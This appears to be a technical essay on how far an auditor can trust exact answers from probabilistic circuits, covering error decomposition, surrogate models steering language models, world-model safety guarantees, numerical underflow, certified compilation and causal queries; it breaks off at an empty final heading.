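# Exact answers from a possibly wrong probabilistic model: how far an auditor can trust them

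## Exact answers from a probabilistic circuit and the ways they can be wrong

Probabilistic circuits are machine-learning models that represent a probability distribution over many variables as a graph, in which weighted sums and products combine simple distributions into a complicated one. Rules about how the graph is built let a computer answer many probability questions exactly, in time proportional to the graph's size, while most other modern generative models can only estimate the answers. The name and common framework come from *Probabilistic Circuits* (Choi, Vergari and Van den Broeck, 2020), an unfinished manuscript that unifies several older models, including sum-product networks and arithmetic circuits.

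Choi and colleagues use a navigation program as their running example. The program holds a joint distribution over the weather, the hour, and a yes-or-no variable for a traffic jam on each street of Los Angeles. A commuter can ask for the probability of rain and a jam on Westwood Boulevard. A commuter who already sees rain can instead ask for the probability of the jam given the rain. This is a conditional query, and the observed rain is its evidence.

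An auditor who receives such a program and a file of its answers has to distinguish two distributions. P is the true joint distribution of rain, hours and jams, and Q is the distribution that the learned circuit represents. An exact answer is a probability under Q, computed without sampling or any approximation beyond rounding in the computer's arithmetic. Exactness doesn't guarantee that the answer is close to the probability under P, so the auditor has to determine how far it can serve as an answer about P.

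### Nodes and structural conditions

Peharz (2026), in *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)*, builds circuits from three kinds of node:

- An input node holds a simple distribution, usually over one variable: a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, say, or a bell curve.
- A product node multiplies the values of its children, the nodes that feed into it. This treats their variables as independent of one another.
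- A sum node takes a weighted average of its children. The weights are non-negative and can always be chosen to add up to 1, so the result is a mixture.

A node's scope is the set of variables its value depends on. To evaluate a circuit, one feeds a value for each variable into the input nodes and works upwards to the top node. The top node returns the probability of that complete combination of values, or its density (probability per unit of volume) if the variables are continuous.

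Nothing described so far makes harder questions easy to answer. With a hundred yes-or-no variables, the probability that a particular one is "yes" is a sum over all combinations of the other 99, about 6 × 10²⁹ terms. Leland (2025) notes in *On the Hardness of Approximating Distributions with Tractable Probabilistic Models* that such problems are #P-hard in general, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula. Circuits avoid this difficulty through two restrictions on their shape.

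A circuit is *decomposable* if the children of every product node have disjoint scopes, meaning that they share no variables. It is *smooth* if the children of each sum node all have the same scope. *On Relaxing Determinism in Arithmetic Circuits* (2017) shows in a lemma that, when the circuit is multiplied out into a sum of terms, decomposability ensures that no term contains conflicting values of a variable (such as A=1 and A=0), and smoothness ensures that every term contains a value for every variable.

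Without smoothness, a circuit can count some probability more than once. Suppose a sum node gives weight 0.5 to a distribution over A alone and weight 0.5 to a distribution over A and B. Summing its value over all four combinations of A and B counts the distribution over A twice, once for each value of B, so the total is 1.5 instead of 1. *A Compositional Atlas of Tractable Circuit Operations* (Vergari, Choi and colleagues, 2021) points out that a polynomial-time procedure can make any circuit smooth, but making a circuit decomposable takes more computation.

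When both conditions hold, the huge sum breaks up. Adding over the values of an unwanted variable passes straight through a sum node, because the marginal of a mixture is the mixture of the marginals. At a product node, the addition affects only the one factor that contains the variable. All the additions therefore move down to the input nodes, where each distribution over a single variable adds up to 1. In practice, one replaces the input nodes of every unwanted variable with the number 1 and evaluates the circuit once. According to Vergari and colleagues, this takes time proportional to the number of edges, provided that the input nodes are easy to integrate, and the two conditions together are both necessary and sufficient for integrating over arbitrary sets of variables in a single pass. A conditional probability is a ratio of two such evaluations.

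Finding the single most probable combination of values requires a third condition, determinism, which means that at most one child of each sum node is non-zero for any given input. The review *Building Expressive and Tractable Probabilistic Generative Models* (2024) states that smoothness and decomposability are not enough for this task. An auditor should therefore treat exactness as depending on both the circuit and the type of question.

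### A circuit small enough to check by hand

Let A=1 stand for rain and B=1 for a jam. The top node is a sum node with weights 0.6 and 0.4 over two product nodes. In the product with weight 0.6, A=1 has probability 0.9 and B=1 has probability 0.8. In the product with weight 0.4, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.3. The circuit is smooth, since both products cover A and B, and decomposable, since each product keeps A and B in separate factors. To get the probability of rain, replace the B inputs by 1:

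Q(A=1) = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62

For rain and a jam together, keep both inputs:

Q(A=1, B=1) = 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.456

The probability of a jam given rain is the ratio:

Q(B=1 given A=1) = 0.456 / 0.62 = 0.7355

Peharz shows that conditioning turns a circuit into another circuit of the same shape with new weights. It multiplies each old weight by the probability its component gave the evidence, then normalizes the results. Rain has probability 0.9 in one component and 0.2 in the other, so the weights 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.871 and 0.129, and the probability of a jam is again 0.871 × 0.8 + 0.129 × 0.3 = 0.7355. Before conditioning on rain, it is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60. Rain raises it even though A and B are independent inside each product, because the mixture makes them dependent.

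Someone without the exact method could estimate the answer by drawing 10,000 combinations of A and B from Q, keeping those with A=1 (about 6,200), and calculating the fraction with jams. The standard error, the typical size of the chance deviation, is √(0.7355 × 0.2645 / 6,200), or about 0.006, so the estimate will usually be between 0.72 and 0.75.

Suppose that a jam actually occurs on 60% of rainy occasions. The exact answer is then wrong by 0.1355, and the sampled answer is wrong by 0.1355 give or take 0.006. Taking a hundred times as many samples would reduce the 0.006 to 0.0006 but would leave the 0.1355 unchanged, because more samples only bring the sampled answer closer to the exact one, which has the same error.

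Sampling error becomes a serious problem when the evidence is rare. If rain had a probability of one in a thousand, 10,000 draws would contain about ten rainy ones, and the standard error would be around 0.14, as large as the model's own error. Exact inference removes the sampling error but does not add training data. A training set of 10,000 records would also contain only about ten rainy ones, so the fitted circuit has to fill the gap with patterns from the other records. Whether that is sensible depends on the circuit's structure.

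### Inference, finite data and the model family

It helps to split the total error of one answer into parts. Call the set of distributions that a circuit can represent, as its weights and input distributions vary, its family. Write Q\* for the member of the family that the fitting procedure would reach with unlimited data from P. Then, for any one question,

reported answer − P = (reported answer − Q) + (Q − Q\*) + (Q\* − P)

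Inference error is the difference between the reported answer and Q. It is zero, apart from rounding, when a smooth and decomposable circuit answers a marginal or conditional query. Other kinds of model do have inference error. Peharz's survey of the alternatives lists variational autoencoders, which yield only an estimated lower bound on the likelihood of a data point; generative adversarial networks, which generally have no density to evaluate; and normalizing flows, which have exact densities but no easy marginals or conditionals.

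The difference between Q and Q\* comes from finite data and from any training run that stopped at a poor solution. It is the only possible source of error in the rain example, because a sum node over two products can represent every distribution over two yes-or-no variables. One product can cover the cases with A=1 and the other those with A=0, each with its own jam probability. So if the true rate is 0.6 and the circuit's is 0.7355, the fault lies in the data or the training. With 50 rainy records, an observed rate has a standard error of about 0.07, so a miss of 0.1355 is about two standard errors and can be put down to bad luck. With 5,000 rainy records, the standard error is 0.007, and the auditor should suspect that the records don't come from the population they are supposed to describe, or that training failed.

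The difference between Q\* and P is the error from misspecification. A model is misspecified if no setting of its parameters equals P. Suppose the circuit in the example is reduced to a single product node, so it can only represent distributions in which rain and jams are independent, and P is exactly the two-component mixture above. Fitting on unlimited data then gives 0.60 for the probability of a jam given rain, but the true value is 0.7355. More records make the estimate more stable but don't correct this error. Peharz adds that circuits can represent any distribution if they may grow without limit, though the necessary size may be infeasible. This is of little help to an auditor, because the circuit being audited has a fixed size.

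These errors can have opposite signs and cancel out, so one answer that matches the world is weak evidence that each error is small.

### The case for exact inference

Anyone can inspect a probabilistic circuit's graph and certify in advance how much computation an exact answer will take. Choi and colleagues complain that more expressive models compute even basic marginals through approximations "with little to no guarantees", so models that fit the data better have become worse tools for reasoning. Exact inference also helps auditors diagnose wrong answers. Because inference adds no error, a wrong answer comes from the data, the training or the model family, and an auditor need not wonder whether more sampling would have changed it.

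One circuit also works for any choice of evidence. A neural classifier learns the probability of a label given all the features, and Peharz notes that nobody can meaningfully use it to predict some features from the others. A circuit models the whole joint distribution, so one can simply sum out missing values. *Reliable Fusion of Conflicting Experts* (2026) uses a circuit to combine several predictors that each see one kind of input. The circuit models their predictions jointly with the target, and the combined decision is an exact conditional probability. The paper calls exact marginals and conditionals the "chief advantage" of circuits over general neural models.

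The answers are also consistent with one another because they all come from a single distribution. Peharz connects this with the Dutch book argument that a gambler whose betting odds do not correspond to any probability distribution will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. He calls the argument a sanity check, since it rules out incoherent odds but does not show that coherent ones are good. For example, the rain circuit passes this check but is wrong by 0.1355.

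Similarly, he says a decision is optimal on average if the loss function captures what people care about, the distribution is the true one, and the computation is exact. A circuit can guarantee exact computation. But he warns that if a model strays too far from reality, its inferences are worthless ("garbage in, garbage out").

The main disagreement is over what a model must give up to provide exact answers. The structural conditions exclude many compact models, and an approximate answer from a better model can easily be more accurate. In the rain example, sampling from a model whose probability was 0.61, with a standard error of 0.006, would give an estimate far closer to the truth than the exact 0.7355. Peharz replies that tractable models often compete well with intractable ones. That is an empirical claim from someone who has spent ten years building tractable models, and an auditor would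 want to see it hold for the data at hand.

### Exactness as a reason for trust, before and after 2023

For some years many researchers drew the stronger conclusion that exact inference made circuits reliable. Peharz, Trapp and colleagues (2018) stated this view clearly and early in *Probabilistic Deep Learning using Random Sum-Product Networks*. They picked circuit structures at random, trained them like neural networks, and reached 98.19% accuracy on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, against 98.32% for an ordinary neural network. They wrote in the abstract that the circuits had "well-calibrated uncertainties", and they titled one section "SPNs know what they don't know" (SPN stands for sum-product network).

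In the main experiment behind that title, the researchers trained a circuit on MNIST and then tested it on photographs of house numbers and on handwritten digits from a different collection. The circuit's likelihoods for these foreign images were well separated from those for MNIST test images. As a control, the researchers computed a matching quantity from the ordinary network, and its histograms for the foreign and MNIST images overlapped heavily.

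It was reasonable to be excited about this result, but it is narrower than "well-calibrated" suggests. Calibration normally means that events given a probability of 70% happen 70% of the time, and the experiment compared the likelihoods of inputs without checking stated probabilities against frequencies. The circuits were also clearly misspecified. Every input node was a bell curve with its variance fixed at 1, and a mixture of such curves always has a variance of at least 1. The corner pixels of MNIST images are almost always black, so their true variance is close to zero. Training therefore could not have made these circuits match P, even with exact inference.

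*Probabilistic Circuits That Know What They Don't Know* (Ventola, Braun and colleagues, 2023) describes circuits as "often assumed to be well-calibrated and robust" to data from unfamiliar sources, mainly because their inference is exact. The paper's experiments refuted this assumption. Ventola, Braun and colleagues attributed the failure to fitted circuits having one set of parameters and no measure of how uncertain those parameters are.

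*Probabilistic Circuits for Uncertainty Quantification* (Herold and von Gaisberg-Helfenberg, 2026) makes a more careful case for circuits than earlier work did. It recommends them as a rigorous alternative to deep networks, which often show "blind confidence" on unfamiliar data, because circuits can compute exact marginals, conditionals and moments (such as means and variances) without retraining. These are real advantages, but the variance of Q measures how spread out the outcomes are if Q is right, not uncertainty about Q itself.

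*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan, 2026) presents a statistical test of whether a batch of new records is consistent with a trained circuit. The test computes exact averages and variances directly from the circuit, so it needs no held-out calibration data, but this makes the circuit the only standard of what is normal. If the circuit fits its training source badly, a large enough batch of ordinary records can fail the test.

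## Settling what the answer is about and whether it was computed exactly

The rain circuit gives a probability of 0.7355 for a jam given rain. An auditor can use this answer as a claim about the circuit, about another system, or about the streets of Los Angeles. Correct arithmetic is enough to show that Q assigns 0.7355. To say what a route planner predicts or what a language model will do, the auditor also needs a link between that system and the circuit. To say how often rainy streets jam, the auditor needs evidence that Q resembles P. The number can be right as one of these claims and wrong as another, so it helps to decide which claim is being made before checking anything.

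### When an agent plans with the circuit

Suppose a delivery program plans its routes with the rain circuit and avoids Westwood Boulevard whenever the probability of a jam is above 0.7. Jams actually occur on 60% of rainy occasions, so the circuit's answer of 0.7355 is a bad forecast. But the program compares that answer with its threshold, so an auditor who uses it will correctly predict a detour. An auditor who used the true 0.60 instead would wrongly predict that the program takes the boulevard.

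A world model predicts the consequences of an agent's actions. If an agent plans with the circuit as its world model, an answer that is false about the world still correctly reports the agent's belief, where "belief" means only the probability on which the agent acts. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out that checking whether an AI system obeys a rule against giving advice it "believes" to be harmful requires a reliable way to extract its beliefs, which is difficult for black-box models. With a circuit, the auditor can extract a belief by running the query.

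The auditor's query accurately shows the agent's belief only if it uses the same weights and evidence as the agent. If a faulty sensor records a dry day and the agent relies on it, a query conditioned on rain returns a probability that the agent isn't acting on. The auditor also needs to know what each variable meant in the training records. If they counted a "jam" whenever phones on a street moved slowly, the agent's probability of a jam is the probability that phones are moving slowly.

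Even a perfect reading of the circuit covers only part of the agent. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of 163 works, divides the life of such a system into six stages, from data and observations through planning to feedback and updates. It concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety, because errors at any stage can lead to unsafe decisions. In the delivery example, the threshold of 0.7 matters as much as the probability, but an auditor cannot find it by querying the circuit.

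*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that an agent refine a predictive model as it acts and also build a simplified symbolic version that a verifier can analyse. An auditor would need to know which of the two the agent plans with. If it plans with the detailed model, the symbolic version is a surrogate, and answers from it need another check.

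### Surrogates and the triangle inequality

A surrogate Q is a tractable model trained to imitate another model M and queried in its place. Q may differ from M, and M may differ from the world P. An auditor who asks how M behaves needs to worry only about the gap between Q and M, but both gaps matter for a question about the world.

For any event S, the difference between P(S) and Q(S) can't exceed the detour through M(S):

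|P(S) − Q(S)| ≤ |P(S) − M(S)| + |M(S) − Q(S)|

Total variation distance, written TV, is the largest difference of this kind over all events. Each term on the right is therefore at most the corresponding distance. Since this holds for every event, it holds for the event on which P and Q differ most:

TV(P, Q) ≤ TV(P, M) + TV(M, Q)

If M is within 0.10 of the world P and the surrogate Q is within 0.05 of M, no unconditional probability from the surrogate is off by more than 0.15. Conditional answers can be off by more, because dividing by the probability of rare evidence magnifies the error. The triangle inequality also gives TV(P, Q) ≥ TV(P, M) − TV(M, Q), so if M is 0.10 from the world, a surrogate within 0.05 of M must be at least 0.05 from the world. A surrogate that imitates M more closely also reproduces M's errors more closely.

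People who run exact inference on a surrogate can easily overlook how much it differs from the original model. In *On the Hardness of Approximating Distributions with Probabilistic Circuits*, Leland and Choi (2025) study approximating a model with a circuit and then running exact inference on the circuit. They prove that, for any fixed tolerance below 1/4, it is NP-hard to find a model that computes marginals efficiently and stays within that total variation distance of an arbitrary target, so no known method does this efficiently in every case. A particular surrogate may still be very close to the original model, but its builder has to measure the difference.

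### Hidden Markov models that steer language models

The best-developed example is work that uses a circuit to control what a large language model writes. Language models produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Suppose the text must contain the phrase "gets cold". The ideal method would multiply the language model's probability for each candidate token by the probability that the text, continued from that token, will eventually satisfy this constraint. Computing the second probability from the language model isn't feasible, because it means summing over exponentially many possible continuations.

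In *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Kung and colleagues (2024) take the second factor from a surrogate. Their system, Ctrl-G, samples texts from the language model M and trains a hidden Markov model Q on them. In a hidden Markov model, each token depends on an unobserved state, and each state depends only on the one before it. Vergari and colleagues count such models among the probabilistic circuits. Ctrl-G represents the constraint as a deterministic finite automaton, a machine that moves between a finite number of states as it reads tokens and accepts the text if it ends in an approved state. Three states are enough to check for the phrase "gets cold": nothing found yet, "gets" just read, and phrase found.

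Before writing begins, Ctrl-G works backwards from the last position. For every pair of hidden state and automaton state, it computes the probability of ending in an approved state. Then, at each step, it samples the next token with probability proportional to

M(token, given the text so far) × Q(constraint met, given the text so far and the token)

The finished text is certain to satisfy the constraint. If a token would make the constraint impossible to satisfy, the second factor is zero, so Ctrl-G never picks it. At the final position, the factor is 1 if the text satisfies the constraint and 0 otherwise. The guarantee depends only on which values are zero. Zhang and colleagues note that setting every non-zero value to 1 would turn Ctrl-G into a purely logical filter, so the guarantee would hold even if the hidden Markov model were poorly trained.

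The non-zero values are exact probabilities under Q, but Ctrl-G uses them as estimates of probabilities under M. Suppose the text must contain "gets cold" and so far reads "The soup". The language model gives "gets" a probability of 0.2 and "is" 0.8. Under the hidden Markov model, the chance of eventually meeting the constraint is 0.5 after "gets" and 0.05 after "is". The products are 0.10 and 0.04, so Ctrl-G writes "gets" 71% of the time. If the language model's own chance of meeting the constraint after "gets" were 0.3, the correct figure would be 60%. The finished text contains the phrase either way, but an auditor would be wrong to report 0.5 as the language model's probability of meeting the constraint after "gets".

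These estimates affect the quality of the writing. When Zhang and colleagues asked for a sentence ending "in the park", a tool that only ruled out impossible tokens added the phrase to an unrelated fragment, while Ctrl-G wrote "A man and a woman are walking in the park". In a larger test, they paired a language model of 7 billion parameters with a hidden Markov model of about 2 billion, trained on 5 million sampled texts. Every output satisfied its constraint, and human raters scored 92% of the story continuations and 79% of the insertions above 3 out of 5. These ratings suggest that the hidden Markov model is a useful guide, but they are indirect evidence that its probabilities match the language model's.

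*TRACE Back from the Future* (Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck, 2025) presents a successor that gives up this certainty. It steers text away from properties such as toxicity, which have no simple logical definition. A classifier scores a finished text by multiplying one weight per token, and this product form keeps the sum over continuations tractable. The expected score is exact under the hidden Markov model, and Weng and colleagues say they have moved the main approximation into the one-off training of that model. The weights also only imitate an automatic toxicity scorer, and the product form makes the imitation less close than a neural classifier's. On GPT-2 Large, a small language model from 2019, TRACE still cut the estimated chance of at least one toxic text in 25 attempts from 25.4% to 2.6%. A variant reached 1.6% by reshaping the exact score before using it, so the text is no longer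 steered by the expected score that TRACE computed. This variant's text was also somewhat less fluent.

Weng and colleagues also tested how much the surrogate's quality matters. The average worst-case toxicity was 0.195 with a hidden Markov model trained on 1 million samples and 0.189 with one trained on 10 million. They call the effect significant. It makes sense that more training data would lower toxicity, but a difference of 0.006 between two models is weak evidence of how large the effect is.

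How good the imitation is also depends on the prompts. *Learning Structured Reasoning via Tractable Trajectory Control* (2026) describes a hidden Markov model deliberately overfitted to mathematics. Its builders took 2,000 prefixes from a set of mathematics problems, generated 500 tokens for each, and repeated this 1,000 times. They explain that ordinary text differs too much from mathematical reasoning, and that they only needed the surrogate while training on those same problems. Control improved, and the choice was sensible for that purpose, but it would be a mistake to use the same surrogate to audit the language model's behaviour on medical questions.

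An auditor can measure the gap between the two models on a single constraint by sampling from the language model. Suppose the hidden Markov model gives the constraint a probability of 0.5, but only 300 of 1,000 sampled continuations satisfy it. The standard error is about 0.014, so the gap of 0.2 is too large to be sampling error. For a constraint that the language model satisfies once in 100,000 continuations, the same test would take millions of samples.

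### When the claim is about the world

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a family of approaches, called guaranteed safe AI, with three components. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, showing that the system meets the specification "with respect to the world model".

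That qualification leads to the main objection. A proof about the model applies only to the model, and the world may be too complex for anyone to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues raise this objection themselves and offer three replies.

Dalrymple and colleagues first reply that the world model should include uncertainty about itself, so that the guarantee weakens when the model is less reliable. In their simple example, the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, so a plan that is provably safe in the model is safe in the world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, this lower bound is only 37%, and raising it to 99% would require an ε of about 0.00001. The formula is sound if ε bounds the chance of error at every step, but the proof can't establish that bound. Someone has to estimate ε from data, and Dalrymple and colleagues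 say that people should assume conditions will shift, partly because powerful AI will create new situations.

They also argue that an AI system dangerous enough to carry out complicated plans reliably would show that accurate world models are possible. This seems right, but the system's model might be one that no human can read or check. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that a model of human behaviour may have to be less readable to be accurate. They propose specifying a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. A wider set more plausibly contains the person's true behaviour, but makes it harder to prove anything.

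The remaining reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is the most persuasive of the three replies, and anyone who makes it also grants the auditor's point. An explicit assumption is easier to challenge, but proving a theorem from it adds no evidence that it is true. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example that even a perfect theory of physics would not settle whether a molecule is toxic to humans, because the answer depends on facts about human cells that someone must observe.

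They rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide. A trained black-box simulator ranks near the bottom, causal models fully audited by human experts rank higher, and models formally verified against physical law rank near the top. A circuit fitted to traffic records belongs closer to the bottom than the top. Exact inference doesn't raise its rank, because the ranking depends on how the model was built and checked.

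By 2026, work on this question had turned towards measuring how far learned models are from what they represent. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* cites research in which learned models have a measurable abstraction error, and argues that agents should detect and correct deviations as they operate. This answers the objection better than a fixed model does, though measurements from an agent's past interactions are weak evidence about situations unlike any it has met. Yu's October 2026 review still lists measurements that would connect a model's behaviour to safety in operation as open work. The objection therefore stands for now, and a proof or an exact answer about Q supports a claim about P only as far as separate evidence connects the two.

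### Checking the structure and the sums

Whichever claim the auditor is checking, the answer must be what Q assigns. The auditor can start by checking the graph with a short program that works upwards from the input nodes in one pass, recording each node's scope and testing the product nodes for decomposability and the sum nodes for smoothness.

Replacing every input with the number 1 and reading the top node is not a substitute for this check, because the result shows that the probabilities sum to one only if the circuit already has the properties in question. For example, a faulty product node that multiplies two copies of an input with A=1 at 0.9 and A=0 at 0.1 has values of 0.81 and 0.01, which add up to 0.82, yet the shortcut returns 1. The non-smooth circuit from the previous section also passes, although its values add up to 1.5.

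The auditor can catch both faults by brute force. They pick about ten yes-or-no variables, fix all the others at arbitrary values, and evaluate the circuit on all 1,024 combinations. The results should sum to the value of a single evaluation with those ten inputs replaced by 1. Repeating this with different variables and fixed values makes it unlikely that a software fault will go unnoticed, even in a circuit with hundreds of variables.

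The auditor can also check a file of answers without the circuit, using the law of total probability. The probability of a jam must equal its probability given rain, weighted by the chance of rain, plus its probability given no rain, weighted by the chance of no rain. In the rain circuit, the probability of a jam given no rain is 0.3789, so

0.62 × 0.7355 + 0.38 × 0.3789 = 0.60

This sum matches the direct answer. If the file gave 0.45 for a jam given no rain, the sum would be 0.627, and at least one entry would be wrong. Passing the test shows that the answers agree with one another. They could still all come from an outdated copy of the circuit, so the auditor should recompute a few from the copy in use.

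### Numbers too small for the computer

A circuit with the correct structure can still return nonsense because computers can't store arbitrarily small numbers. An MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so a product node over all of them multiplies 784 factors. If each factor is 0.5, the product is about 10⁻²³⁶. Single precision, the usual format for training neural networks, can't hold a positive number below about 10⁻⁴⁵, so it stores zero, an error called underflow. Double precision goes down to about 10⁻³²⁴ and can store this product, but if each factor is 0.25, the product is about 10⁻⁴⁷² and double precision underflows too.

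A conditional probability then becomes zero divided by zero. Some programs prevent the resulting error message by adding a tiny constant to both numbers, which makes them report a probability of 1 for any query. Densities can cause the opposite problem, overflow, because they can exceed 1 and their product can grow too large to store.

The usual fix is to store logarithms. The logarithm of 0.25⁷⁸⁴ is about −1,087, which any format can hold, and multiplication becomes addition. At a sum node, the program has to factor out the largest term before converting back from logarithms, because converting each term separately would bring back the underflow. To get a conditional probability, the program subtracts two logarithms and converts only the difference.

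Bryant (2025), in *Numerical Considerations in Weighted Model Counting*, measured how often double-precision arithmetic fails in weighted model counting. This method adds up the weights of all the solutions of a logical formula, and many exact inference programs reduce probability questions to it. Bryant ran 1,000 counts with non-negative, randomly generated weights, and 628 failed, 419 by overflow and 209 by underflow. He had designed these tests to be difficult, but 45 counts still failed with the weights that originally came with his 100 formulas. His solution is to attach a separate 64-bit exponent to each number, which greatly extends the range of representable values.

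Rounding is a much smaller worry, as long as all the weights are non-negative. Adding non-negative numbers never magnifies their relative errors, and multiplying them adds the errors together. For a common class of compiled formulas, Bryant proves that the number of digits lost grows at most with the logarithm of the number of variables. With up to 10 million variables, double-precision arithmetic keeps at least eight correct digits if nothing overflows or underflows.

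Negative weights remove this protection, because two nearly equal numbers can cancel and leave mostly rounding error. Bryant describes formulas for which no fixed number of digits is enough. He recommends interval arithmetic, which carries a lower and an upper limit through every step, or, as a last resort, exact fractions. Auditors should ask which method a program uses, because "exact" can be used loosely. In a 2020 competition for weighted model counters, the organisers accepted any answer within 10% of the reference value. They later tightened this to 0.1%.

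### Certificates for compiled circuits

Some circuits come from a compiler, a program that converts an explicit logical formula into a circuit. A faulty compiler could produce a circuit that is smooth, decomposable and numerically stable but represents a different formula. The checks above would all pass. What the auditor needs is a proof that the circuit and the formula are equivalent. (A circuit learned from data has no source formula, so there is nothing for such a proof to compare it with.)

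Capelli's *Knowledge compilation languages as proof systems* (2019) laid some of the groundwork with certified circuits, in which every endpoint that rejects a combination of values is labelled with a condition that the combination violates. A program can check these labels in polynomial time. Capelli and others later built a compiler that issues certificates, but Bryant, Nawrocki and colleagues found that its checker would accept a wrong circuit (*Certified Knowledge Compilation with Application to Formally Verified Model Counting*, 2025).

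The weakness was a proof rule that let the compiler add a condition as long as the formula still had at least one solution. For example, with three yes-or-no variables, the formula "x₁ or x₃" is true for six of the eight combinations. Under the rule, the compiler could add the condition "x₂ or not x₃", which leaves only four. If each variable is independently true with probability 0.5, the certified circuit would give a probability of 0.5 for an event whose probability is 0.75. Bryant and colleagues confirmed that the compiler and checker had this flaw, and fixed it with a stricter rule that preserves every solution.

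In their own system, an existing compiler called D4 builds the circuit, another program writes a proof that the circuit matches the formula, and a small checker verifies the proof. They proved the checker correct in Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer can verify mathematical proofs. Neither the compiler nor the proof writer needs to be trustworthy, because the checker will reject a bad proof. Of 123 competition problems that D4 finished within 4,000 seconds, the system fully verified 111. For seven others, it could prove only that every solution of the circuit is a solution of the formula, so the circuit may be missing some of the formula's solutions. It produced no proof for the remaining five. Producing and checking a full proof typically took 12.5 times as long as compilation.

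A verified answer still depends on Lean's core, on the conversion of Lean code into machine code, and on the checker having read the right formula. Bryant and colleagues address the last of these by having the checker print the formula it read, so anyone can compare it with the original file. They also report never catching D4 producing an incorrect circuit in thousands of runs. For an auditor with limited time, a missing certificate is therefore a smaller worry than a formula or fitted circuit that describes the world badly.

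## Checking how the evidence came about

Even if the circuit passes every check so far and Q equals P exactly, its answers can mislead. A conditional query computes how often the event occurs among the cases in which the evidence holds, regardless of why it holds. Those may be the wrong cases if someone brought the evidence about by a decision, or if a value is missing because of what it was.

### Observing a setting and choosing it

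A factory machine has a protective cut-off that the staff can switch on, and they mostly do so when the load is high.

| Load | Share of the time | Cut-off on | Failure without cut-off | Failure with cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Low | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

The cut-off reduces failures at both loads. A small circuit can match this table exactly, with a sum node over four products, one for each combination of load and cut-off. The weights are 0.45 for high load with the cut-off on, 0.05 for high load with it off, 0.05 for low load with it on, and 0.45 for low load with it off. Conditioning gives

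Q(failure given cut-off on) = (0.45 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.05) / 0.5 = 0.275

Q(failure given cut-off off) = (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.1) / 0.5 = 0.14

A manager who took these as advice would rip the cut-off out. But 90% of the cases with the cut-off on are high-load cases, against 10% of those with it off, so the comparison is mostly between high load and low load. If the manager switches the cut-off on or off by decision, the load stays high half the time:

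failure with the cut-off switched on = 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.175

failure with the cut-off switched off = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.30

The order reverses. Setting a variable from outside like this is an intervention, written with "do" in causal notation, as in P(failure | do(on)). Both pairs of numbers are correct. An insurer who finds the cut-off already on and wants to forecast a failure should use 0.275, while someone deciding whether to switch it on needs 0.175. The circuit returns 0.275 to both unless someone changes the query.

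### What the records cannot settle

The correction above relied on knowing that the load influences the cut-off and not the other way round. Suppose instead that the staff switch the cut-off on at random half the time, and run the machine harder when the cut-off is on because they feel protected. The load is high 90% of the time when the cut-off is on and 10% of the time when it is off. Every combination of load, cut-off and failure has the same probability as before, so the records look the same and so does Q. But switching the cut-off on now raises the failure probability from 0.14 to 0.275.

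No calculation on Q alone can distinguish between these two stories. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) credits Judea Pearl, and Elias Bareinboim and colleagues, with the general result that one cannot in general answer questions about interventions from observational data without structural assumptions, regardless of the amount of data or the size of the model.

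The usual way to supply the assumptions is a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences. In the original story, the arrows run from load to cut-off, from load to failure and from cut-off to failure. Darwiche (2022), in *Causal Inference Using Tractable Circuits*, explains how to compile such a graph into a circuit whose parameters keep their causal meaning. For the machine, the circuit adds up, over the two loads,

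(probability of the load) × (probability of the cut-off setting at that load) × (probability of failure at that load and setting)

Conditioning on the cut-off being on means using 0.9 and 0.1 as the middle factors and dividing by 0.5. Intervening means setting the middle factors to 1, because the staff's habits no longer decide the setting, and evaluating the circuit once, which gives 0.175. Both kinds of query take time proportional to the size of the circuit.

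The graph also has to be complete enough. Darwiche notes that observational data always determine the effects of interventions if no hidden cause feeds into more than one of the recorded variables. If a hidden cause feeds into two, the data determine some effects but not others. In the machine example, suppose nobody recorded the load. In 13.75% of the records, the cut-off was on and the machine failed, and in another 50% the cut-off was off. The records don't show how often the machine would have failed in that 50% with the cut-off on, so the probability of failure if someone switches it on could be anywhere from 0.1375 to 0.6375. If someone switches it off, the range is 0.07 to 0.57. These ranges overlap, so the records don't show whether the cut-off helps.

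Answering questions about what would have happened in a particular case takes still more information. In an example that Darwiche borrows, 48.3% of patients go untreated and die, and 1.05% of all patients go untreated and die but would have survived with treatment. The probability that treatment would have saved an untreated patient who died is therefore 0.0105 / 0.483, or about 2%. Computing it required both the exact rule by which each variable responds to its causes and the distributions of the hidden causes. An auditor who finds an answer about what would have happened should ask where those rules came from.

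### Interventions in circuits learned from data

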